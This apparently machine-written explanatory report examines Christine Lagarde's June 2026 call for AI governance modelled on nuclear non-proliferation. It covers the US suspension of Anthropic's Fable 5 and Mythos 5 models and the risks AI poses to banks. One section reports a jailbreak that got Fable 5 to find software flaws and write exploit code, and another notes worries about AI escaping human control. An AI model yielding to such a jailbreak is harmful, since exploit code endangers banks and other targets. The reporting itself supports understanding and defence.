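# Christine Lagarde's June 2026 call for AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation

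## What was the setting of Lagarde's call?

On 17 June 2026 Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in a speech in Venice that artificial intelligence could set off financial crises. According to The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), she also called for global governance of AI modelled on the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Those agreements aimed at non-proliferation, which means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more holders. Under arms control, by contrast, rival states agree to limit the weapons they already hold. The difference matters for AI because a rule against new holders does not restrict existing ones, and in June 2026 nearly all the companies with the most capable models were American.

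### The ECB and its president

The ECB is the central bank of the euro area, the 21 countries that use the euro. Its main task under the EU treaties is to keep prices stable, which it does mostly by setting interest rates. Since 2014 it has also directly supervised the area's largest banks. Its supervisors examine a bank's capital, lending and computer security, and can order it to fix weaknesses. Both jobs give the ECB a stake in financial stability, which means that banks, markets and payment systems keep working through shocks.

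These powers cover only the financial system. The ECB can tell a bank to manage the risks of an AI model it uses, but it cannot tell the model's developer how to build, test or sell it. Within the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. The ECB also cannot negotiate a treaty on AI. National ministers in the Council authorise such talks for the EU as a whole, and the Commission normally conducts them. The ECB has a right to give opinions on draft EU laws that touch its field, but that right does not extend to designing a worldwide regime. Lagarde's call was therefore advocacy, and the governments she addressed had no obligation to act on it.

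Lagarde is a lawyer by training and was France's finance minister from 2007 to 2011, through the worst of the global financial crisis. She then led the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and monitors the world economy, until she became ECB president in 2019. Her long experience of international negotiations may make her more inclined than a career central banker to use a treaty as a model, though this is a guess.

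### A symposium about work

Lagarde made the call at the 19th annual meeting of COTEC, a group of three foundations, one each in Italy, Spain and Portugal, that promote innovation. The meeting was titled "Rethinking work in the age of AI: Transformation, Opportunity, Governance" (COTEC, 2026). It opened on the evening of 16 June at La Fenice, the Venice opera house, and moved the next day to the Giorgio Cini Foundation on the island of San Giorgio Maggiore.

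Three heads of state attended: President Sergio Mattarella of Italy, King Felipe VI of Spain and President António José Seguro of Portugal, who was at his first COTEC meeting. Mattarella (2026) gave Lagarde a special welcome in his opening greetings, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec*. All three influence public debate, but none heads a government, so Lagarde was not addressing people who could open treaty talks.

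The participants also produced what Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Mattarella to the EU* describes as a trilateral memorandum on AI. According to 9colonne's *Mattarella warns tech giants AI must not leave citizens as passive users*, the three national COTEC foundations signed it to safeguard workers' rights and guide the digital transition in the south of the EU. A memorandum between foundations does not bind Italy, Spain or Portugal, and it is unrelated to the kind of agreement Lagarde had in mind.

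Mattarella's speech came closer to her theme. He argued that AI differs from earlier technological revolutions because it reaches skilled mental work (analysis, design, advice, support for decisions) as well as routine tasks. He also saw a problem of sovereignty, because a very small number of private companies control the technology. In Il Sole 24 Ore's translation, he accused them of claiming "to disregard, if not to override, every rule" in areas that until recently belonged to states alone. Bastianello (2026), in *Mattarella all'Ue*, reports his appeal to the EU to move from stating principles to making concrete decisions. Mattarella said that strategies had been discussed enough and that member governments should drop their timidity and stop holding back common action. He added that no country could imagine facing the challenge alone.

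Felipe VI had made a similar point about timing, saying that if Europe arrives late, it will depend on decisions others make. The week's news included an obvious example.

### Mythos and the worry about banks

On 9 June, eight days before the speech, the American AI company Anthropic released a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) in two versions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs alongside smaller AI systems called classifiers, which check each exchange and block requests that look like attempts at hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive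 cybersecurity programme.

Access to Mythos 5 was restricted because it can find and exploit software flaws better than any earlier model and all but the most skilled human experts. An attacker with such a model can search a bank's vast collection of software for a way to reach its money, while a bank with the same model can look for the same flaw and fix it first. Who has access, and when, is therefore a security question as well as a commercial one.

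European institutions had not been among the first to get access to Anthropic's models. The Next Web wrote of Europe's "struggle" to get access to Mythos. The European Commission had gained access to the company's latest models only shortly before the events of mid-June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a report that originated with the Financial Times.

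The ECB had already told euro area banks to tighten their defences against attack tools that use AI, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, had called for stronger safeguards. In the week before the Venice speech, Kristalina Georgieva, Lagarde's successor at the IMF, warned that AI of the Mythos class "can be used to destroy the financial system," according to The Next Web. The article doesn't give the context of the remark, so it is hard to tell whether she meant a present danger or one that a determined attacker might someday create. The heads of the IMF and the ECB both described AI as a threat to the whole financial system within about a week of each other.

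At a press conference in Frankfurt on 11 June, Lagarde and the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, announced a rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the bank's three key interest rates (Lagarde and Vujčić, 2026, *Press conference*). This was two days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and one day before the US government cut off access to them, so Lagarde could not have been responding to the cut-off in Frankfurt, though she did in her Venice speech.

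### The cut-off of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive. Export controls are legal restrictions on supplying technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models and those of its competitor OpenAI stayed available.

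The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the single demonstration of an exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi K2 series is open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order withheld from foreigners a capability that they could already download, and this finding was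 a weak reason for withdrawing Fable 5. The tests do not show that the model was harmless in general.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, objected on different grounds. She told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it kept allied governments from using the model for cyber defence just when they were supposed to be doing so. The US government presented the order as a matter of national security, and an official suggested that fixing the jailbreak could settle the dispute.

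Restoring access took more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, confirms that the restrictions ended and adds that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to give more partners at home and abroad access to Mythos 5, the version of most interest to a bank's security team.

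### Ninety minutes

Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*, a short item the newspaper machine-translated from Italian, gives a very different duration of the suspension. It reports Lagarde saying in her Venice speech that access to the most advanced models "was suspended for 90 minutes" over the weekend, and calling this a clear reminder of Europe's vulnerability.

The interruption lasted much longer than the 90 minutes given in the English text of Lagarde's remarks. When she spoke on 17 June, the models had been unavailable for almost five days, and Fable 5 did not come back for another two weeks. The figure probably comes from the government's deadline, since the Irish Times, citing a person close to Anthropic, reports that the company was given 90 minutes to comply. Lagarde most probably said that access ended at 90 minutes' notice, or within 90 minutes, and the preposition was mistranslated. This is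 an inference from the news of the preceding days, not from her text, but it fits her argument much better, because losing the most advanced models at such short notice is a stronger example of deep vulnerability than a 90-minute outage.

The timing also fits, because for Europeans the cut-off happened over the weekend. Anthropic received the order late on Friday afternoon in Washington, when it was almost midnight in Venice, and the 90 minutes it reportedly had to comply ended at 12:51 a.m. on Saturday, Italian time. The 90-minute figure comes from a single unnamed source, and Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately. The two accounts are compatible if the order was binding at once and the company had 90 minutes to carry it out.

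### What Europeans made of it

The cut-off came only days before the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, met in France. They were discussing AI there on the day Lagarde spoke in Venice, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due at their working lunch. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes allies who arrived unsettled after discovering that the United States could shut them out of its best models overnight. The phrase "kill switch" was circulating. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, accepted that powerful models might justify security measures but objected to any that discriminate against trusted partners. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the order had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

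*The Anthropic episode*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, is more sceptical. It points out that the models became unavailable in the United States just as they did in Europe, and attributes the distinction between Americans and foreigners to the wording of the statute rather than to any strategy against allies. This seems right about the motive, as far as anyone outside the US government can judge. It does less to answer the worry about dependence, since a European bank that loses a tool overnight is no better off if American banks lose it too.

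According to the same analysis, the order's security logic relied on nationality as a crude proxy for dangerousness. The order covered a French or British specialist defending critical infrastructure but not an American cybercriminal.

That criticism bears directly on Lagarde's proposal, because the order of 12 June was itself a kind of non-proliferation measure. One government judged a technology dangerous and tried to keep it out of foreign hands without consulting other countries. *Dependence Day?*, by France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warns that AI could change from a mass-market good into a scarce resource controlled by a few. Five days after the cut-off, with the models still unavailable, Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited the cut-off as proof of European weakness. In the same speech, she reportedly called for a global system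 modelled on the one that keeps nuclear weapons in few hands.

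## What did Lagarde say in Venice, and what did reporters add?

The Next Web wrote that Lagarde wanted global AI governance modelled on "the Cold War-era non-proliferation agreements", but did not quote her on the point. No transcript of the speech has turned up in English, Italian or French, so any account of what she meant by a nuclear-style system has to start from this paraphrase. A transcript could settle several questions about her meaning.

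COTEC Europe's advance programme, *Rethinking work in the age of AI*, scheduled Lagarde to speak from 12.50 to 13.10, just before the closing speeches by the three heads of state. At an ordinary speaking pace, twenty minutes is about 2,500 words. The Next Web and three short items in Il Sole 24 Ore together quote roughly 300 words, and the Italian paper's English versions are machine translations. None of these reports gives the order in which she made her points, so readers have to infer it from how the points fit together.

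### The argument of the speech

Her premise was that AI is coming whatever Europe does. The Next Web quotes her as saying, "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations," and adding that Europe could prepare itself. Il Sole 24 Ore reports her as saying that we cannot hold AI back but can prepare, so that people benefit from it and are protected from its threats. These are probably two translations of the same passage. Unfortunately, only The Next Web includes the words about regulations, which bear directly on what kind of global system she could have had in mind.

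She argued that Europe is badly placed to prepare because it depends on systems from a handful of companies, and that this dependence grows daily as the systems improve. Her example was the suspension of Anthropic's models the previous weekend. Il Sole 24 Ore's English text places the companies in "a single country within that jurisdiction", which makes little sense because the jurisdiction is already a country. The Italian word *Stato* can mean either a country or a state within a federation. Lagarde most likely said that the companies were in a single American state, California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters. That would be an even narrower concentration than the translation suggests.

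She then turned to finance, telling a conference about work that financial crises had "destroyed more jobs and wiped out more savings than technology ever has". Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB* has "wealth" instead of "savings". The comparison led to her claim, in the same item, that the ECB can best serve Europeans by ensuring that AI does not turn into a financial crisis.

The reports describe two ways that could happen. One is an attack on the banks. The Next Web reports that the ECB has tested 109 banks against a severe AI-powered cyberattack scenario, and that most of the weaknesses it found are now fixed. Lagarde said she would write to bank chief executives to make sure they were ready for such attacks and understood that resilience would take serious investment.

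The figure of 109 matches the number of banks in the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, an exercise in which a supervisor checks how banks would cope with a severe imagined event. The test assumed that an attack had already got through a bank's defences and examined how the bank would recover. The ECB's description of it did not mention AI, so if The Next Web was referring to the same exercise, either Lagarde or the reporter added the reference to AI.

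The other danger is a collapse of the AI investment boom in the United States. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Markets* reports that she expected such a collapse to make loans more expensive and destroy jobs in Europe. But she said that growth in private debt was contained and that she did not see such a crisis emerging now. The Next Web, whose headline describes AI triggering financial crises, left out this qualification, which makes the speech seem noticeably more alarming.

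For Europe, she proposed careful oversight and a capital markets union, a long-standing plan to join the EU's national markets for shares and bonds so that savings in one country can finance companies in another. The Next Web does not report how she connected this plan to AI. The connection is probably that European AI companies and data centres need more investment than national markets can easily supply.

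It is unclear where in the keynote the call for global governance came. The Next Web put it in the opening paragraph, as news reports do with whatever seems most striking, but none of the three Il Sole 24 Ore items mentions it. If the keynote had been built around nuclear-style governance, the Italian coverage would probably have mentioned it, so the passage may have been only a sentence or two long.

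### What the coverage added

The Next Web wrote that nuclear treaties worked because they created a shared framework between adversaries. This is the reporter's explanation, and Lagarde may not share it. The article also says that, in her view, AI's threat to the financial system calls for an equally coordinated international response. This may be a fair summary of something she said, but it is not a quotation. It is therefore unclear from the reports whether she wanted a global system to address a financial crash, attacks with AI hacking tools, or AI that escapes human control.

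The article also calls the comparison "unprecedented from a sitting ECB president", though Lagarde had come close to making it three months earlier. In *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, a lecture given in Bologna on 5 March, Lagarde (2026) proposed cooperation in three layers. Countries would reform the global institutions they already share, such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization. Allies would work more closely together, above all on the supply of computer chips. Rivals would agree on the minimum needed to avoid disaster.

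She offered Cold War arms control as a "partial precedent" for cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, she said, but both were vulnerable, recognised that the alternative was worse, and worked on the principle of "trust but verify". She called the precedent partial because economic vulnerabilities are uneven. A Chinese restriction on critical raw materials, for example, could shut down other economies within weeks.

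Lagarde thought agreement might be easier to reach on AI. She argued that every country stands to lose from AI that disrupts financial markets, escapes human control or makes it easy to defraud its citizens on a large scale. Even rivals should therefore be able to negotiate a basic code of conduct, starting with openness about the most dangerous capabilities and ways to manage incidents before they escalate.

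So the claim that her comparison was new is true only in a narrow sense, because she spoke of arms control in March and, reportedly, of non-proliferation in June. She may have repeated the arms control comparison in Venice and the reporter used the wrong term. The Next Web explained the comparison as a framework between adversaries, which describes arms control at least as well as non-proliferation. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but it cannot be ruled out from a paraphrase.

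Some coverage also made Lagarde's call sound firmer. *Lagarde Urges Nuclear-Style AI Treaty After 109-Bank ECB Test*, published by the cryptocurrency site Yellow, changed "governance" to "treaty" in its headline but not in its text. MEXC (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange, republished the story the next day. The Next Web's own article had already shifted partway from governance towards a treaty.

| Where | Wording |
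| --- | --- |
| The Next Web, opening paragraph | governance "modelled on the Cold War-era non-proliferation agreements" |
| The Next Web, summary | governance "like nuclear non-proliferation treaties" |
| The Next Web, closing line | "The treaties do not [exist]" |
| Yellow, opening paragraph | governance "modeled on Cold War nuclear treaties" |
| Yellow, headline | "Nuclear-Style AI Treaty" |
| MEXC, summary | "nuclear-style global rules" |

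A treaty binds the states that ratify it, whereas governance can range from treaties to voluntary standards. Yellow's opening also widens the model beyond non-proliferation, because "Cold War nuclear treaties" include agreements that capped the superpowers' own arsenals. Yellow's article isn't independent evidence of what Lagarde said. Its phrasing is so close to The Next Web's that Yellow probably rewrote that article, or else both outlets drew on the same agency report.

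Reporters also changed her remark about jobs. In the quotation, she compares the damage done by past financial crises with the damage done by past technologies, but doesn't say how bad an AI crisis would be. The Next Web summarizes this as a forecast that AI could cause crises "worse than job losses", and Yellow repeats it in similar terms.

### What she left open

None of the reports specifies who would run the system, what it would control, which countries would belong to it or how it would penalise violations. A twenty-minute speech leaves little room for such detail, and Lagarde may have said more than the press reported. But what the system would do depends mostly on these four choices. A body that inspects data centres and a committee that shares warnings about dangerous models could both claim to follow the nuclear example.

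Lagarde's other statements fill some of the gaps. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce* reports that on 5 November she hoped the United States and China, as the leaders in the field, would join an international framework for AI. She came closest to specifying what to control in her Bologna lecture, where she referred to "the most dangerous capabilities" but did not say who would decide what counts as dangerous. She named no AI agency on either occasion.

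She did not mention penalties for AI either. In the Bologna lecture, she also imagined an accord under which major economies would keep essential goods flowing in times of tension, with "transparent monitoring and clear consequences for violation", but she attached no such conditions to the code of conduct for AI. That may have been an oversight, or she may have thought rivals would accept less in a field where they are racing each other.

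### Three possible meanings

Taken literally, non-proliferation would mean limiting who may hold the most dangerous AI systems. This conflicts less than it seems to with her statement that AI cannot be stopped "even with our sound regulations". Governments let nuclear power reactors spread while trying to stop the spread of weapons, and someone could likewise accept that AI will be used in every office while wanting to restrict access to a few systems. Her letters to the banks are also consistent with this meaning, since a supervisor would want banks to be ready for attacks even if the restrictions mostly worked.

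Europe's position is the bigger difficulty, because such limits would favour the American companies that already hold most of the best systems. In the same speech, Lagarde complained about the effects of one such restriction, the order of 12 June. By September she was arguing that Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off. Stan (2026) reports in *Lagarde* that the United States hosts 75 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Europe 5 per cent, a gap that Lagarde described as a bargaining chip against Europe.

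Lagarde could hold that view and still favour restrictions, provided Europe was among those holding the technology. One passage in her Bologna lecture suggests this position. She wanted allies to act together on measures including export controls to "prevent leakage of critical technologies". She was discussing supply chains, particularly chips, rather than finished AI models, but the aim of keeping a technology inside a trusted group is the same.

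She may instead have meant that rivals should accept shared limits on their AI systems and allow inspection. This fits her premise better, because arms control deals with weapons that neither side expects to abolish. It also explains the word "our" in "even with our sound regulations". European rules alone cannot bind developers in California or China, so she may have been arguing for a wider agreement, not admitting that rules are useless. The best evidence for this reading is the phrase "trust but verify" in the Bologna lecture.

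The lecture only partly supports it, though. Openness about dangerous capabilities would be useful, as would procedures for handling incidents, but neither limits what anyone may build. And a state can be open about its systems without letting foreign inspectors check them. Lagarde praised verification as a Cold War principle but did not ask for it when she discussed AI, so attributing a plan for inspections to her goes beyond what she said.

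The remaining possibility is that she was making a general appeal for countries to cooperate, and used the nuclear comparison to convey how serious the matter was. This reading is consistent with her premise, since so general an appeal would conflict with almost nothing. Her remarks in November sound much like such an appeal. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, she wanted an international framework that would encourage innovation and protect the public, and she wanted it in place before an accident happened. The Radiocor report does not mention a nuclear comparison, limits or inspectors.

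In November she also said more about the dangers. She spoke of AI that might acquire "a life of its own", with no human control and no off switch, and gave the example of an air traffic control system that slips out of control after malicious interference. These remarks help explain her June statement. She appears to accept that AI as a technology can't be stopped, but wants international rules to prevent particular systems from becoming impossible to switch off.

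She probably had in mind a modest agreement including the United States and China, with some openness about dangerous systems and a way to handle accidents. That is more definite than a general appeal but well short of shared limits with inspection. The Next Web's wording most plainly means a restriction on who may hold the technology, but that reading fits worst with her complaints about dependence. This judgement is based heavily on her remarks in March and November, and the missing passage from June could overturn it.

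## Why would a central banker ask for this?

Lagarde's reason was financial. *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*, a Chinese-language report from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), paraphrases her call more fully than the English coverage does. It reports her saying that "some form" of global governance for AI was ultimately needed, similar to the non-proliferation agreements that kept the world safe at the height of the Cold War. It then quotes her on making sure that the technological revolution does not become a financial crisis. The report's wording makes it more likely that "non-proliferation" was her own term, but doesn't prove it, because both outlets may have worked from the same agency story.

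According to 信報財經新聞, she also said the real risk was less AI itself than the turmoil that could follow the arrival of something so disruptive. Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports that central bankers meeting two weeks later at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, agreed that AI could create problems they could not yet imagine.

Lagarde and her colleagues have described three fairly specific ways AI could lead to a banking crisis: a cyberattack, too many banks relying on the same few suppliers, and a collapse of the AI investment boom. A treaty would help much more with some of these than with others.

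### A cyberattack on many banks at once

Banks mostly run on software written by other companies, and many use the same products. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of those products can use it against dozens of banks on the same day. If the attack corrupts the databases that record customers' balances, a bank cannot safely make payments because it no longer knows how much each customer has. Companies and other banks expecting those payments run short of cash. Customers whose cards have stopped working may withdraw money from banks that still function, in case those are next. A bank facing heavy withdrawals has to borrow at high rates or sell assets quickly at poor prices, so the IT failure leads to financial losses.

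Central banks normally stop a run by lending to sound banks until the panic passes. That works less well when a bank has lost its records, because a loan can't restore them and the central bank can't easily judge whether the bank is sound without them.

Sarah Breeden is the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In *Agents of change*, a speech at Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) called AI's hacking ability her "most proximate" concern in that area. She said AI is already helping defenders find flaws. But once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Installing patches in a hurry is also risky. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

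It is uncertain whether an outage would lead to panic. In 2018 a botched computer migration locked up to 1.9 million customers of the British bank TSB out of their accounts, some for weeks. It cost TSB about £330 million, but there was no run on other banks. No cyberattack had caused a banking crisis by the time Lagarde spoke. An attack on many banks at once could frighten people far more than trouble at one, and Breeden wants authorities to treat such an attack as more likely than they used to. Lagarde's concern seems to have grown since June. EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by November she considered AI-amplified cyber risk the biggest immediate threat to global finance.

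### The test of 109 banks

Reports differ on whether the test of 109 banks that Lagarde mentioned in Venice simulated an attack using AI. The Next Web calls the scenario an "AI-powered" cyberattack, while 信報財經新聞 calls it a major cyberattack and links AI only to her letters to bank chief executives.

The ECB (2024) ran a cyber resilience stress test of 109 banks between January and July 2024. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. They had to show that they could activate their crisis plans, inform customers and the police, work out which services were down, keep operating with workarounds and restore their data from backups. Supervisors chose 28 banks for a tougher version, in which each had to actually recover its IT systems, provide evidence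 that the recovery had worked and host a visit from inspectors.

The ECB concluded that banks had plans in place but needed to get better at meeting their own recovery targets, assessing their dependence on outside suppliers and estimating what an attack would cost. Claims Journal's *Banks Need to Prioritize Spending on Cyber Defenses, ECB Says* (2024) reports that several banks showed material weaknesses in responding to the simulated attack. The ECB used the results in its yearly review of each bank, but they did not affect the extra capital it advises banks to hold.

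This is almost certainly the test Lagarde meant, and it did not involve AI. The number of banks matches, and two years is a plausible time for them to have fixed most of the weaknesses, as she said they had. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) is about a study of the 2024 test, but it wrongly says that the ECB launched the exercise in April 2026, which makes it seem like a newer test. *Cyber risk and bank supervision lessons from the ECB cyber stress test*, which summarises that study, uses data from 2019 to 2024 and dates the test's announcement to March 2023. The Next Web probably combined two neighbouring remarks, one about the test and one about the letters.

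So the banks' results come from a test that the ECB designed before models like Mythos existed. They still have some value, because a bank needs working backups however the attacker got in. But the ECB's description of the test covers each bank's own plans, not what would happen if many banks and their suppliers failed together, or if new attacks arrived while a bank was still recovering from the last one.

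The study is more encouraging for supervisors than the test results. A bank that improves its security also protects the banks connected to it but pays the whole cost, so banks tend to spend too little. *Disciplining digital risk*, the working paper behind the summary, identifies "laggard" banks that were spending too little for the risks they faced, and compares the change in their spending after the announcement with the change at other banks. According to Cyprus Mail, laggards raised their security spending by an average of 81 per cent, against 45 per cent across the sector. The number of critical systems past their supported life fell by 41 per cent.

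The ECB achieved this without fines, capital charges or public naming. Laggards that received little attention from supervisors barely changed, which suggests that scrutiny caused the change. The comparison could still be misleading if something else pushed laggards harder than other banks in the same years. New EU rules on digital resilience, which banks had to meet by January 2025, could easily have done so.

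### Too many banks using the same models

Lagarde warned in Venice that AI would bring "new concentrations of risk". By the autumn, nearly nine in ten of the large banks the ECB supervises were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Only a few companies make the leading models, and much of the computing happens in a few cloud providers' data centres.

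One danger is that a supplier fails. If banks use the same model to screen payments for fraud and it stops working, they have to let payments through unchecked or hold them up. The cut-off of 12 June was a poor test of this danger, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and hardly any bank could have come to depend on it. A sudden loss would do more harm after banks had spent a few years building a model into their systems and cutting the staff who used to do the work.

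The other danger is that the models work but all do the same thing. Suppose many firms let AI agents trade for them, and the agents read the same bad news and sell the same bonds. The price falls, which prompts other agents to sell, and banks holding the bonds take losses. Lenders who had accepted the bonds as security then ask for more security, which forces further sales. People have caused such spirals without AI, but similar models could make them faster and more common.

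There is little evidence yet that this is happening. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research, though she expected this could change quickly. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to simulate markets full of AI agents and learn which design features make them herd. Firms that use the same supplier's model might still trade quite differently if they give it different data and goals. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches if faulty models caused a meltdown.

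### A collapse of the AI boom

The investment boom could cause a crisis even if every AI system worked perfectly. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Lagarde said in Venice that US technology investment had passed its level during the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. She added that seven companies made up almost a third of the US stock market and that their debts had grown.

*The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post on the ECB's blog, argues that share prices are likely to fall at some point even if today's prices are rational. While a technology is small, its failure hurts only the people who invested in it, and they can spread that risk by owning other assets. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, investors can no longer escape the risk by diversifying. They then demand a higher return for holding shares, so prices fall unless profits grow fast enough to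 make up for it. The post also describes the more familiar explanation, that overconfident investors pay too much. It does not predict when prices would fall, and it accepts that they could rise a long way first.

A fall in American technology shares would reach Europe mainly through investment funds. Euro area households have about €440 billion in these shares, held through funds that track an index, so they often don't realise how concentrated their savings are. If prices drop sharply and savers ask for their money back, the funds have to sell, which pushes prices down again. Insurers and pension funds lose money as well. Companies then find it harder to borrow and hire fewer people. Andersson and colleagues stop there, but banks would soon lose money too, as weaker companies and newly unemployed workers default on loans.

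A central bank could help burst the AI bubble it is worried about by raising interest rates to control inflation. A Fortune (2026) article on a BIS warning describes markets that had stayed high on the assumption that the year's oil shock would be temporary and the AI boom would continue. If inflation persists, central banks have to raise rates, which makes data centres more expensive to finance and makes profits expected far in the future worth less today. The ECB had raised rates six days before the Venice speech.

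### One time in seven

Lagarde said that when share prices and private debt rise significantly together, a financial crisis follows within two years one time in seven. Il Sole 24 Ore does not give her source, but the figure in the best-known research on the question is considerably higher.

In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They defined a crisis as either a banking panic or a fall of more than 30 per cent in bank shares amid widespread bank failures. They sorted each country's years by how fast debt and asset prices had grown over the previous three years. In the table below, "booming" means that debt growth was in the top fifth of all years in the study and asset-price growth was in the top third.

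| Previous three years | Crisis within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business debt and share prices both growing at a middling rate | 4.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Share prices booming, business debt growing at a middling rate | 2.2% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Business debt and share prices both booming | 13.3% | 26.7% | 45.3% |
| Household debt and house prices both booming | 14.0% | 26.3% | 36.8% |

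Across all countries and years, the chance of a crisis starting in a given year was about 4 per cent, or roughly 8 per cent over two years. Lagarde's figure of one in seven is therefore less than double the normal risk. Greenwood and colleagues found a risk of about one in four over the same two-year span, more than triple the normal risk.

One in seven is almost exactly their figure for one year, so someone may have attached it to the wrong period in the ECB's drafting, the reporting or the newspaper's machine translation. Or she may have used a study with a looser definition of a boom. If the table's category included the top two-fifths of debt growth instead of the top fifth, the two-year risk would drop to about 17 per cent, close to her figure. Either way, if this research is the right guide, her figure was too low.

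The row for booming shares and middling debt is the most relevant to June 2026, because Lagarde also said growth in private debt was contained. The two-year risk in that row was 8.9 per cent, hardly different from normal. A stock market bubble is much less dangerous to banks when people have not borrowed heavily to pay for it. This supports her statement that she did not see a crisis emerging yet. The main thing to watch is therefore how technology companies pay for their data centres. Breeden reported that they had mostly used their own cash and shareholders' money, but that borrowing was rising rapidly, sometimes in new and complex forms.

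These percentages come from a small number of booms. Business debt and share prices were both booming in about 75 country-years, many of them consecutive years of the same boom. The difference in crisis risk from the middling case is statistically significant over three years but not over one. The paper also supports Lagarde's claim that Europe would not remain a bystander. In 2007 Germany had no boom of its own, but about a third of the countries in the study did. Taking those booms into account, Greenwood and colleagues put Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37 per cent, and Germany had a crisis the next year.

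### Where the ECB's powers stop

The ECB can do a good deal about these risks by making banks test their backups, keep spare suppliers and hold enough capital to survive a crash. In her opening speech at Sintra, *Back to basics in an uncertain environment*, Lagarde (2026) credited European supervision with making banks sturdier, and noted that the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California had not destabilised them. She also admitted that oversight of non-bank financial firms had not kept pace. Those firms include the investment funds through which an American crash would reach Europe.

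Lagarde also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, *Tenth annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board*), which looks for dangers across the whole financial system. It can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot give orders. EU authorities have gained some oversight of the cloud companies that banks depend on most.

None of these bodies can stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model that is good at breaking into banks, or make a developer in California delay a release until the banks are ready. Better defences reduce the damage from each attack, but the number and quality of attacks depend on decisions these bodies don't control. This is the most solid reason for a central banker to want an international agreement, and it has little to do with Lagarde's personal views on AI.

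It applies mainly to cyberattacks, though. Keeping the best hacking tools away from criminals would give banks time to repair their software. That time could be short unless the agreement also covered open models, which Breeden, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated may trail the most advanced closed models by only four to eight months. But even a few months would help a bank with thousands of patches to install.

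Non-proliferation would not stop banks relying on the same few suppliers, and could make the problem worse, since barring new holders of the best models also bars new suppliers. It could also help set off a collapse in AI investment. In her Bologna lecture, Lagarde said that the largest training runs cost close to a billion dollars, while serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Developers therefore need a worldwide market to recover their costs. She said that leading American technology companies earn about a quarter of their revenue in Europe, and that "the investment logic would collapse" if outright restrictions or clashing standards split the market. An agreement would avoid most of this damage if it restricted only a few dangerous capabilities, but might not if it kept whole models from whole countries.

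### From Beijing to Bologna

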